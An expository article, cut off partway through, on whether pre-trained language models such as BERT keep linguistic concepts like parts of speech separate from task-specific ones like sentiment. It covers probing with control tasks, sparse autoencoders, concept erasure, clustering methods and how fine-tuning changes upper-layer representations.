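# Task-specific concepts and general linguistic concepts in pre-trained language models

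## What counts as a linguistic concept and what counts as a task-specific one

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words by training on a very large amount of text. In the process, it also learns to represent much about language that nobody labelled for it, such as which words are verbs and which are place names. Engineers then adapt the model to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, which changes what it represents. Researchers disagree about how far knowledge of the language and knowledge of the task stay separate inside the model.

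The film review sentence "uneven , self-conscious but often hilarious spoof ." is labelled "positive" in the Hugging Face copy of SST-2, a dataset of review sentences with sentiment labels. A model might represent several linguistic concepts in it. By part of speech, "uneven", "self-conscious" and "hilarious" are adjectives, "but" is a conjunction, "often" is an adverb and "spoof" is a noun. By semantic class, "but" marks a contrast and "spoof" names a kind of thing. These descriptions would also be true of the same words in a cookbook. The sentiment of the whole sentence is a task-specific concept, because it is what a model has to predict in SST-2. Here it is positive, even though two of the three adjectives are criticisms.

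### Tokens, layers and training

Much of the early research used BERT, a small model by the standards of 2026. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018). BERT first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000; "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The base version then passes the tokens through 12 layers in turn, each of which computes a list of 768 numbers, or vector, for every token. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. The layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so "uneven" has a different representation in a film review than in a report on road surfaces.

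BERT also places a special classification token (CLS), which doesn't represent any word, in front of every input. When a task needs one label for a whole sentence, the final representation of CLS serves as a summary of the sentence. GPT-type models process text from left to right, so a token at the front cannot summarise the text that follows. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* that the token just before the label provides the summary in these models.

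Pre-training needs no hand-made labels. The procedure picks 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and trains BERT to predict the originals from the context. It also trains BERT to predict whether one passage actually followed another. Training on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia produces the base model.

Fine-tuning then adds one small output layer, which turns the CLS representation into a score for each label, and continues training on labelled examples. This changes all the parameters, including those set in pre-training. With about 67,000 labelled examples from SST-2, the base version of BERT reached 93.5 percent accuracy. Devlin and colleagues add in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, so the change at CLS is likely to look large in any before-and-after comparison.

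Larger models can also do a task from a prompt alone. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) includes a prompt with an instruction to classify reviews by sentiment, several labeled reviews, and a new review with the label left blank. The model's continuation of the text is its answer. No parameters change, so there is no fine-tuned model to compare with the base model, and any representation of sentiment found in the model must come from pre-training and the prompt together.

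Five tasks recur in the research:

- Sentiment classification decides whether a review sentence is positive or negative, usually on SST-2.
- Hate speech or toxicity detection sorts online posts. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, used the labels hate, offensive and normal; other work uses toxic and non-toxic.
- News topic classification assigns an article to a subject area, often on a dataset called AG News.
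- Natural language inference takes two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The usual dataset is MNLI.
- Part-of-speech tagging gives a grammatical label to every word, where the other four give one label to the whole input.

### Latent, linguistic and task-specific concepts

A latent concept is a group of representations that a discovery method finds in a model without using labels. One such method is clustering, which groups nearby vectors. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, loosely define a concept as a group of words that are meaningful together, such as names of ice-hockey teams, first-person singular verbs, or words that begin with "anti". One group can have several properties, as in a cluster they found in BERT of words that end in "-est" and are also superlative adjectives.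 Dalvi and colleagues use the name "latent concept" only for groups in which a human annotator recognises some relation. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, call every cluster an "encoded concept", whether or not anyone can name what its members share.

A linguistic concept is a category that linguists defined beforehand and that applies regardless of the model's task. Examples include comparative adjectives ("greener", "taller") and the months of the year. Durrani and colleagues used 48 part-of-speech tags, 73 semantic tags, and two sets of syntactic categories.

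A task-specific concept is a latent concept whose members are associated with one label of the task. In the scheme of Durrani and colleagues, the reference list for positive sentiment consists of words that appear only in positively labelled sentences. They treat each occurrence of a word separately because each has its own representation. Each occurrence takes the label of its sentence, so "uneven" in the spoof review counts as positive, and a "positive" concept need not consist of words of praise.

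To connect what a method discovers with what people have defined, both teams set a threshold. A latent concept C matches a category K when

(number of members of C that belong to K) ÷ (number of members of C) ≥ θ

with θ at 90 percent for Dalvi and colleagues and 95 percent for Durrani and colleagues. The papers call this "alignment". The measure runs in one direction only: a cluster of twenty past-tense verbs matches "past-tense verb" perfectly, even if thousands of other past-tense verbs lie elsewhere.

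These definitions overlap, because "linguistic" describes where a category comes from and "task-specific" describes its relation to a set of labels. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging, close to 84 percent of its latent concepts matched a part-of-speech tag, compared with at most 23 percent in the base model and under 5 percent in the final layers of a BERT fine-tuned for sentiment. For the tagger, "past-tense verb" is both a category from linguistics and a label of the task, so it makes no sense to ask whether the task's concept pushed out the linguistic one. The distinction is meaningful only where the labels are not themselves grammatical categories, as with "toxic" or "positive". Even there it is not perfectly clear, since "hilarious" is a word of praise whether or not a model has been fine-tuned for sentiment.

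### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen representations to test whether it can predict some property from them. To probe for parts of speech, they train it on word representations paired with the correct tags, then test it on new sentences. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each tag with Ah + b, where h is the word's representation and A and b are learned, and predicts the tag with the highest score.

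A high score has two possible explanations, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to tell apart. Either the representation encodes the property, or the probe has enough capacity to learn the task by itself. Their remedy is a control task. Every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it in every context, so that "hilarious" might count as a preposition throughout. There is no grammar to find here, and a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure of interest is then

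selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

On representations from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on real tags, 97.3 percent, but scored 92.8 percent on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 to 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Anyone who claims that linguistic information is in one layer and not in another has to say which measure the claim is based on.

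Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe compared, although a separate test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The weakness is the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. Representations carry the identity of the word, so a control score depends partly on how easily a probe can read that identity. Hewitt and Liang suspected this effect in ELMo's first layer. Selectivity is probably best used only as a guard against mistaking what a probe has memorized for what the representation encodes.

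Researchers still regularly use selectivity to study newer models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it to follow 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts through the pre-training of two Pythia models, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses it as the main measure for both encoder and decoder models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the selectivity of linear probes for inflection on Chinese text rises from 0.05 at the bottom of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.41 at the top, while selectivity for the lexeme (the dictionary word behind an inflected form) stays at about zero. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task and on the control task could be either both low or both high.

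### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that somebody has labelled, whereas researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for structure without labels. They build sparse autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (a combination of neurons).

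A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns a representation x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength in this input. The number of features, m, usually exceeds the length of x; Bricken and colleagues went from 512 features up to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

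‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand one is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting the balance between them. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations can add up to the same x. Allowing only a few features to be active at once makes it possible to work out which ones they were. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty also makes features compete, since each active feature adds to the penalty and must improve the reconstruction enough to offset it. A common variant, TopK, keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

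A sparse autoencoder could represent "hilarious" in the spoof review with both an adjective feature and a praise feature, whereas ordinary clustering has to assign the word's vector to exactly one group. This difference between the methods may explain some of the disagreement over whether task concepts displace linguistic ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a concept can split across several features or be absorbed into a more specialised one, so an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. The survey also distinguishes between a feature that predicts sentiment, one that can steer it, and one that the model itself uses to decide, and each claim needs its own test. The same cautions apply to crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models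 at once.

### Three meanings of "separable"

Task-specific and linguistic concepts may be separable by location, meaning that a discovery method finds them in different layers or in different clusters of the same layer. Durrani and colleagues test this by counting how many clusters in each layer match a part-of-speech tag and how many match a sentiment label.

Linguistic and task-specific concepts may also be separable by direction. Two properties can share a token and a layer but vary independently, like the latitude and longitude of a point on a map. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction captures most of sentiment in a range of models, with praise at one end and criticism at the other. Part of that signal sits on tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas and names. When the models classified sentences from film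 reviews without any labelled examples, deleting the direction removed 76 percent of the accuracy above chance, and deleting it only at commas removed 36 percent. The representation of a comma evidently encodes the review's sentiment so far as well as whatever marks the comma as punctuation, and a search for separate clusters could easily miss this.

In the strictest sense, linguistic and task-specific concepts are distinct if one kind of information can be removed while the other stays. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main technique for testing this, which deletes a linguistic property from BERT's representations and checks whether word prediction suffers. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, yet deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0 percent before, 94.2 after). A probe can therefore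 detect a property in a representation even if the layers above don't use it. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information, by contrast, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1 percent to 12.3.

That second figure overstates the dependence. The deletion method trained one classifier after another and removed the directions each relied on, 585 in all, from vectors of 768 numbers. Removing 585 random directions was enough to cut accuracy to 56.5 percent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion, so the method could not show whether the model relied on parts of speech. They then used LEACE, a newer method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a concept, and needed to remove only 45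 directions. Accuracy fell to 71.0 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for random deletion. This suggests that BERT's word prediction does depend on parts of speech, but much less than the 2020 result suggested.

Even a precise deletion may damage the rest of the representation. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites earlier findings that linear removal also removes task-relevant information, and notes that several remedies preserve that information only by giving up the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the target concept. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, attribute the damage to correlations between concepts. Their method confines each edit to the region where natural representations lie. In tests that included 13 language models, it gave the best results so far on removing information that non-linear classifiers can detect.

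The three tests can disagree. If most of the praise in a set of reviews comes from adjectives, a model could have distinct directions for "adjective" and "praise" that are still correlated, and erasing one would harm the other. Clusters might look thoroughly mixed even when a careful deletion works well. No deletion could succeed in a model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, because the linguistic information is the answer to the task.

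## How clustering finds concepts in a pre-trained model

Much of the evidence on whether linguistic and task-specific concepts occupy different places in a model comes from clustering. Dalvi and colleagues developed the method on BERT before any fine-tuning. Later studies of fine-tuned models use it with few changes and take the BERT results as a baseline.

### From sentences to clusters

Dalvi and colleagues randomly selected 250,000 sentences from a collection of 2018 news text containing 359 million tokens. The selected sentences contained about 5 million tokens, far too many to cluster, so the team dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words such as "the", "of" and "but". This left about 210,000 tokens.

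They ran the sentences through BERT and saved a vector for each remaining token at each of the 12 layers and at the embedding layer below them, where the vectors do not yet reflect the surrounding words. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. Because each occurrence of a word has its own vector, different occurrences can end up in different clusters.

The clustering works from the bottom up, separately for each layer:

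1. Every vector starts as a cluster of its own.
2. For every pair of clusters, the algorithm computes how much a merger would increase the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their clusters.
3. It merges the pair with the smallest increase.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until K clusters remain.

The rule for choosing the pair is Ward's criterion. For clusters A and B, the increase is

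cost(A, B) = (|A| × |B|) ÷ (|A| + |B|) × ‖a − b‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of vectors in the two clusters, a and b are their means, and ‖a − b‖² is the squared Euclidean distance between the means (the sum of the squared differences over all 768 numbers). Two single vectors at a squared distance of d cost d/2 to merge. Two clusters of 100 vectors whose means are equally far apart cost 50d, so large clusters stay apart unless their means are very close.

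The algorithm never undoes a merger. *Analysis of Ward's Method* (2019) points out that each merger is the best choice for the next step but can make later steps worse. The final clusters are a reasonable grouping of the vectors, but not necessarily the best one.

The formula also helps explain why the team removed common words. *Weighted Clustering* (2011) proves that if two points have enough weight, Ward's method keeps them apart until the last merger. A common word with thousands of nearly identical vectors would behave much like a heavy point and fill clusters by itself. Removing such words avoids this problem, but the study then can't show how BERT groups them, including the pivotal "but" in the spoof review.

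The method does not determine K, the number of clusters. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to seven models and tried two standard ways of choosing K. The first was to pick the point where adding clusters stops improving the fit much, but the fit kept improving until many clusters had fewer than five words. The second gave its best score at only 10 clusters. Both teams chose K = 1000 by inspection, as a compromise between huge clusters and tiny ones, so the number is not evidence that a layer of BERT contains a thousand concepts.

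The number of tokens is small because clustering them takes a lot of memory. The usual implementation stores the distance between every pair of vectors, which means n(n − 1)/2 distances for n vectors, or about 20 billion for 200,000 vectors. Dalvi and colleagues put the memory required at about 400 gigabytes, although the vectors themselves would fit into less than one. Doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the memory required. The nearest-neighbour chain algorithm can find the same clusters without storing all the distances, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of tokens.

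### What annotators recognised

Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators examine each of 279 clusters chosen at random from the 1,000 in the last layer. The annotators saw the cluster's words together with the sentences they came from, decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. They judged 243 clusters (87.1 percent) meaningful. If a cluster had a sibling, meaning the cluster it would merge with next, the annotators also decided whether the two made sense together. They judged that the two did in 142 of 187 cases.

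Agreement on the two questions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 and 0.64. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. This correction for chance matters because two people who each said "meaningful" 87 percent of the time at random would agree on about 77 percent of clusters. However, the published figures measure each annotator's agreement with the final consolidated answer, which the annotators' own answers helped to determine, so agreement among the annotators themselves was probably lower. The study also had no equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, such as having annotators judge random groups of words, so it's hard to say how much of the 87 percent comes from people's ability to find patterns.

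The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical (about spelling or capitals), 10 morphological and one syntactic. They were told to consider semantics first and syntax second, which would favour semantic labels, so these counts may overstate how much the last layer of BERT groups words by meaning. The counts are also of labels rather than clusters. Several separate clusters share the label for adverbs ending in "-ly", whereas places in Germany and Portuguese names each have their own label.

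Many of the clusters have no counterpart in any standard set of tags. One cluster contains only decimal numbers that occur as percentages, as in "9.6 percent". Its sibling cluster contains decimals that occur as sums of money, as in "9.6 billion euros". A part-of-speech tagger labels all of them "cardinal number". Other clusters separate land animals from sea animals, or soccer players from baseball players, where a standard tagger would mark every player as a person.

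Some clusters reflect associations in the training text. One combines "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also includes "housekeeping" from a headline that mentions no women and praises welfare staff for uncovering an error in benefit payments.

Dalvi and colleagues then extended the hand-made labels to new text. They first assigned each new token to the cluster with the nearest mean, but this was inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes. A classifier trained to predict the cluster from the vector did better, with a precision of 75 percent on held-out data. To raise the precision, they kept only tokens the classifier assigned with a probability of at least 0.97. They obtained 997,195 labelled tokens from two million further sentences and released them as BERT ConceptNet. Since the threshold removes doubtful cases, the dataset probably makes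 BERT's categories look more clear-cut than they are.

### Matching clusters with linguistic categories

Annotating 1,000 clusters at every layer by hand would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues also labelled the words automatically and counted how many clusters matched a category at the 90 percent threshold. They trained BERT-based classifiers on annotated text to assign grammatical and semantic tags. They also looked the words up in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and LIWC, a set of word lists from psychology.

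Sajjad and colleagues turned this comparison into a general framework, ConceptX. It divides the number of words that a cluster shares with a linguistic category by the size of the cluster. Their printed formula divides by the size of the category instead, but an example in their appendix shows that they mean the cluster, because a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective". *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024), a later paper from the same group, prints the formula with the cluster's size as the divisor.

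For example, a cluster might contain the ten words "greener", "taller", "older", "cheaper", "louder", "smaller", "warmer", "shorter", "richer" and "manager". Nine of the ten are comparative adjectives, so the score for that category is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. The cluster matches the category at a threshold of 90 percent but not at 95 percent. It matches the suffix "-er" at both thresholds, since all ten words end in "-er". If the divisor were the size of the category instead of the size of the cluster, and the text contained 300 comparative adjectives, the score would be 9 ÷ 300 = 0.03, and hardly any cluster would match a large category.

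If "shortest" and "richest" replace "shorter" and "richer", the cluster has 7 comparatives and 2 superlatives out of 10 words, and only 8 words end in "-er". The cluster no longer matches any of these categories, even though a reader would name the concept at once. Combining all kinds of adjective into one category brings the score back to 9 out of 10.

In the last layer of BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found these matches:

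| Set of categories | Example of a category | Matching clusters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | past-tense verb | 297 |
| Casing | capitalised first letter | 229 |
| Semantic tags | geographical location | 96 |
| CCG supertags | word that takes a noun phrase on its right | 87 |
| Phrase chunks | first word of a noun phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | nouns for food | 39 |
| Position | first word of the sentence | 35 |
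| Letter strings | words that share "ace" | 20 |
| LIWC | words about religion | 15 |
| Suffixes | words ending in "-ful" | 5 |

When the team merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 30 to 50 percent. Part of the rise comes from the coarser tags themselves, because any group of words is more likely to be 90 percent nouns than 90 percent plural nouns. The rest may arise because BERT distinguishes nouns from verbs more consistently than it distinguishes singular from plural nouns.

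The choice of words also affects these figures. Sajjad and colleagues discarded words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept up to ten occurrences of each remaining word, whereas Dalvi and colleagues kept the rarer words. When Sajjad and colleagues checked words that occurred two to ten times, they found many more proper nouns in the sample. This may be one reason why casing matches 23 percent of the clusters in Dalvi and colleagues' study but only 7 to 11 percent in Sajjad and colleagues' study. Another difference is that Sajjad and colleagues averaged over all layers.

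A cluster can appear in several rows of the table, so the rows don't add up to the share of clusters with any match. Sajjad and colleagues calculated this share, averaged over layers, and found that it was 47.2 percent for the version of BERT that Dalvi and colleagues used. Across the seven models, it ranged from 43.6 percent for XLNet to 72.4 percent for the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. Using coarser parts of speech and semantic tags raised BERT's share to 61.5 percent.

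Some matches are not evidence of linguistic knowledge. Much of the multilingual models' high score comes from clusters of words that share a string of letters, and that string often has no meaning. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these clusters to the way the models split words into small pieces.

Many unmatched clusters combine several categories. One contains place names and the adjectives derived from them, and another contains verbs of thinking in various tenses. In BERT, 11 percent of clusters reach the threshold only when two grammatical categories are counted together, and 14 percent need three. Other clusters have a clear theme that no tagset includes, such as compound words, and a few have no recognizable theme.

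About half of BERT's clusters match none of the linguistic categories tested, even before fine-tuning. An unmatched cluster in a fine-tuned model is therefore not enough to show that the cluster is task-specific. Researchers also need evidence that its members go with one of the task's labels. Even that would not show that fine-tuning created the cluster. Annotators labelled one of the base model's clusters "negative", for verbs such as "cripple", "distort" and "disqualify". In a model fine-tuned for sentiment, the same cluster would look like a product of the task. To deal with this, Durrani and colleagues extended the matching function to also compare a fine-tuned model's clusters with those of its base model.

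### How the clusters change from layer to layer

Clusters of words that share a string of letters are most common in BERT's embedding layer and become rarer at each layer above it. Clusters of words that share a suffix are most common somewhat higher, in the lower-middle layers. Dalvi and colleagues suggest this is because a suffix often has a grammatical function, as "-ful" does when it turns a noun into an adjective. Few clusters in the lower layers match parts of speech, semantic tags or phrase types, but many more do in the middle and upper layers.

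WordNet and LIWC show the opposite trend, with the most matches in the embedding layer and a steady decline after the middle layers. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to context. Both resources list a word under the same headings wherever it occurs, and the embedding layer likewise contains no information about the surrounding words. A part of speech depends on the sentence, so clusters can match it only after the model has mixed in some context. The published curves show each category relative to its own peak, so they indicate where a category is strongest but not which category has the most matches in a given layer.

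Matches between clusters and parts of speech or phrase types drop sharply in the last layers of XLNet and multilingual BERT, while the ordinary versions of BERT keep most of theirs. ALBERT, which reuses one set of parameters at every layer, changes little from the first layer to the last. Sajjad and colleagues attribute the drop to the pre-training objective, which shapes the last layers most directly. This objective, predicting text, is a task that even a base model has. If a fine-tuned XLNet has few linguistic clusters in its last layers, pre-training could therefore be part of the reason. BERT has more of these clusters to lose, so a loss there is easier to attribute to fine-tuning.

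### Larger datasets, newer models and code

Hawasly and colleagues addressed the memory problem by replacing Ward's method with K-means. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. It stores no distances between pairs of vectors, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. With Ward's method, a 500-gigabyte memory limit restricted the team to between 220,000 and 250,000 words.

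The comparison of K-means and Ward's method used BERT models fine-tuned for tagging, where the categories that the clusters should match were known. On 245,000 words, 60.2 percent of the K-means clusters in the last layer matched a part of speech at the 95 percent threshold, compared with 47.8 percent for Ward's method. The gap was about as large for semantic tags (58.8 to 46.8 percent) and smaller for CCG supertags (70.5 to 67.2 percent). Since the model and data were the same for both methods, the choice of clustering algorithm alone can change the result by 12 points.

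K-means does so well that it is a little surprising, since it works best with round clusters and Dalvi and colleagues had found that BERT's are irregular. It looks weaker in research on speech, however. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) grouped stretches of recorded speech in three languages into words and found that K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which suits language badly because a few words are very common and most are rare. Bottom-up methods were better at recovering the distinct words. The matching function may hide this weakness, because if K-means splits one large category into twenty pure clusters, all twenty count as matches.

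Hawasly and colleagues therefore added a second measure, coverage, the share of linguistic categories that at least one cluster matches. Both algorithms covered 60 percent of the part-of-speech categories. Clustering more data increased part-of-speech coverage by 26 percent in the base version of Llama-2, a 2023 model far larger than BERT. The team also made a first attempt at clustering whole phrases.

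Other researchers have kept the general approach and changed some of the steps. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) treats the CLS token as an additional word, so that clusters can also contain whole sentences. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces clustering with a learned list of codes, which needs fewer computing resources on large datasets. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes its definition of a concept as consistent with Dalvi and colleagues' definition.

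Labelling clusters now takes much less human effort. In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) built an annotation tool that suggests linguistic labels automatically, so that people can concentrate on the clusters no tagset explains. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label the clusters. Human judges accepted 90.7 percent of its labels, and the researchers released about 39,000 labelled concepts. ChatGPT gave no interpretation for 3.3 percent of the clusters, compared with 9.7 percent for human annotators. It may have detected relations that people missed, or it may be more likely to produce a label whether or not one fits.

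In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models trained on computer code. They used K-means with 350 clusters per layer and took syntactic categories from a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical role of every symbol in code. They had GPT-4o label clusters, and an expert accepted 95.8 percent of the labels. Some clusters group tokens by function, such as the mathematical operations "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow".

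Before the team fine-tuned them, the three models differed widely in how many of their clusters matched syntax. In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a syntactic category at the 90 percent threshold. The figure was 274 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, although the team used a version that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, and 96 for UniXCoder. Those 96 clusters covered only five categories, compared with 36 for CodeBERT. The share of clusters with no syntactic match thus ranges from 6 percent in CodeBERT to 73 percent in UniXCoder, so one model's figure can't serve as the baseline for another.

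## The view that task concepts replace linguistic ones in the upper layers

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model avoids the need for a baseline that suits every model. One research group made this comparison twice, with probes in 2021 and with clusters in 2022. The two studies are the main evidence for the view that fine-tuning replaces linguistic concepts with task-specific ones in a model's upper layers.

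There is good reason to expect task concepts to replace linguistic ones in the upper layers. Pre-training requires BERT to predict masked words, which it would do badly without information about whether a gap needs a noun or a verb, so parts of speech stay useful up to the last layer. A sentiment classifier only has to produce a label, which it usually computes from the final representation of CLS alone. The final representations of the other tokens then have no effect on the label, so nothing in the training rewards the top layer for keeping verbs apart from nouns.

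### Probes before and after fine-tuning

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, studied BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised pre-training procedure. They fine-tuned each model on six tasks from a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues introduced in *GLUE* (2018). Two of the tasks were SST-2 and MNLI. The other four all involve pairs of texts:

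- QNLI asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question.
- RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- MRPC asks whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing.
- STS-B asks how similar two sentences are in meaning.

The team trained linear probes on every layer to predict parts of speech, semantic tags and phrase chunks. They also computed Hewitt and Liang's selectivity to check that the probes weren't just memorising words. In BERT, probe accuracy stayed at the level of the base model up to layer 9 for every task except MNLI, where the decline began between layers 5 and 7. Above layer 9, accuracy fell by an amount that varied by task. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose accuracy as early as layer 5, and the drop eventually exceeded 35 percent in RoBERTa and 70 percent in XLNet.

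Models fine-tuned on STS-B, RTE and MRPC kept linguistic information in their higher layers, while models fine-tuned on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI kept it only in their lower layers. The team took this to mean that linguistic information matters more for some tasks than others.

They then looked at individual neurons, meaning the single numbers that make up a representation. The embedding layer and the 12 layers above it have 9,984 neurons in total. The team trained a probe on all of them, ranked the neurons by its weights, and trained new probes on only the top or bottom 5 percent. Before fine-tuning, even the probes trained on the bottom 5 percent predicted parts of speech with more than 91 percent accuracy, so the base models evidently store this information many times over. The next table gives the accuracy of the bottom 5 percent probes after fine-tuning and the size of each training set.

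| Fine-tuned on | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 78.8 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 94.6 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 94.2 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 94.6 | 84.3 | 10.3 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 93.9 | 84.8 | 41.1 |

Probes on the top 5 percent of neurons were almost as accurate after fine-tuning (94.7 to 96.0 percent across all models and tasks) as before (96.0 to 96.7 percent). Even XLNet fine-tuned on QNLI kept its information about parts of speech, though it was concentrated in fewer neurons. In RoBERTa and XLNet, more of these neurons were now in the lower layers, while BERT's stayed roughly where they had been. The 2021 results therefore support the claim that linguistic information leaves the upper layers but remains in the model as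 a whole.

Durrani and colleagues also removed half of each model's layers. Without its top six layers, RoBERTa reached 92.0 percent accuracy on SST-2, compared with 92.2 percent for the full model. Without its bottom six layers, it reached only 83.7 percent, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4 to 61.6 percent. Removing BERT's bottom six layers lowered its MNLI accuracy only from 84.0 to 78.4 percent. The team's explanation is that RoBERTa has linguistic information mainly in its lower layers, so removing them removes nearly all of it, while BERT has more of it in higher layers.

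This fits the replacement view, but it's weak evidence because removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining layers a kind of input they never received in pre-training. The result for the top layers is more informative. If RoBERTa can classify sentiment almost as well with six layers as with twelve, the task doesn't need the upper layers. Task information may end up in those layers mainly because they are closest to the output.

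### The effect of training set size

Training set size could also explain the differences between tasks. In the table, the three tasks that left linguistic information in the higher layers have the three smallest training sets. The largest of these, for STS-B, has 7,000 examples, compared with 67,000 for SST-2.

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, tested this explanation on BERT. One of their probes detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, with 83.2 percent accuracy on the last layer of the base model. MRPC and QQP are both tasks about whether two texts mean the same thing, but fine-tuning on MRPC lowered the probe's accuracy by 3.9 points, while fine-tuning on QQP lowered it by 29.1. QQP has 364,000 training examples, about a hundred times as many as MRPC. Fine-tuning on only 7,000 of them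 lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

The number of parameter updates mattered more than the variety of examples. When the team trained one model on 7,000 QQP examples and another on the full set for the same number of steps, the models' probe accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

The content of the task still makes some difference. With 7,000 examples each, sentiment training lowered the score on swapped words by 4.9 points, while training on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, raised it by 6.1. But the split that Durrani and colleagues found between GLUE tasks may mostly show that longer training removes more linguistic information from the upper layers, so it is not good evidence that judging similarity takes more grammar than judging sentiment. That would still be replacement, but its extent would depend on how long training lasts.

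### Comparing clusters with those of the base model

In their 2022 study, Durrani and colleagues stopped using probes, partly because it is hard to separate what a probe learns from what a representation contains. They instead used the clustering method that Dalvi and colleagues had developed on BERT. They studied BERT, ALBERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned for sentiment classification (SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). For each task, they ran the training data through both the base and fine-tuned models and divided each layer's representations into 600 clusters. They repeated all the experiments with 1,000 clusters and found the same patterns.

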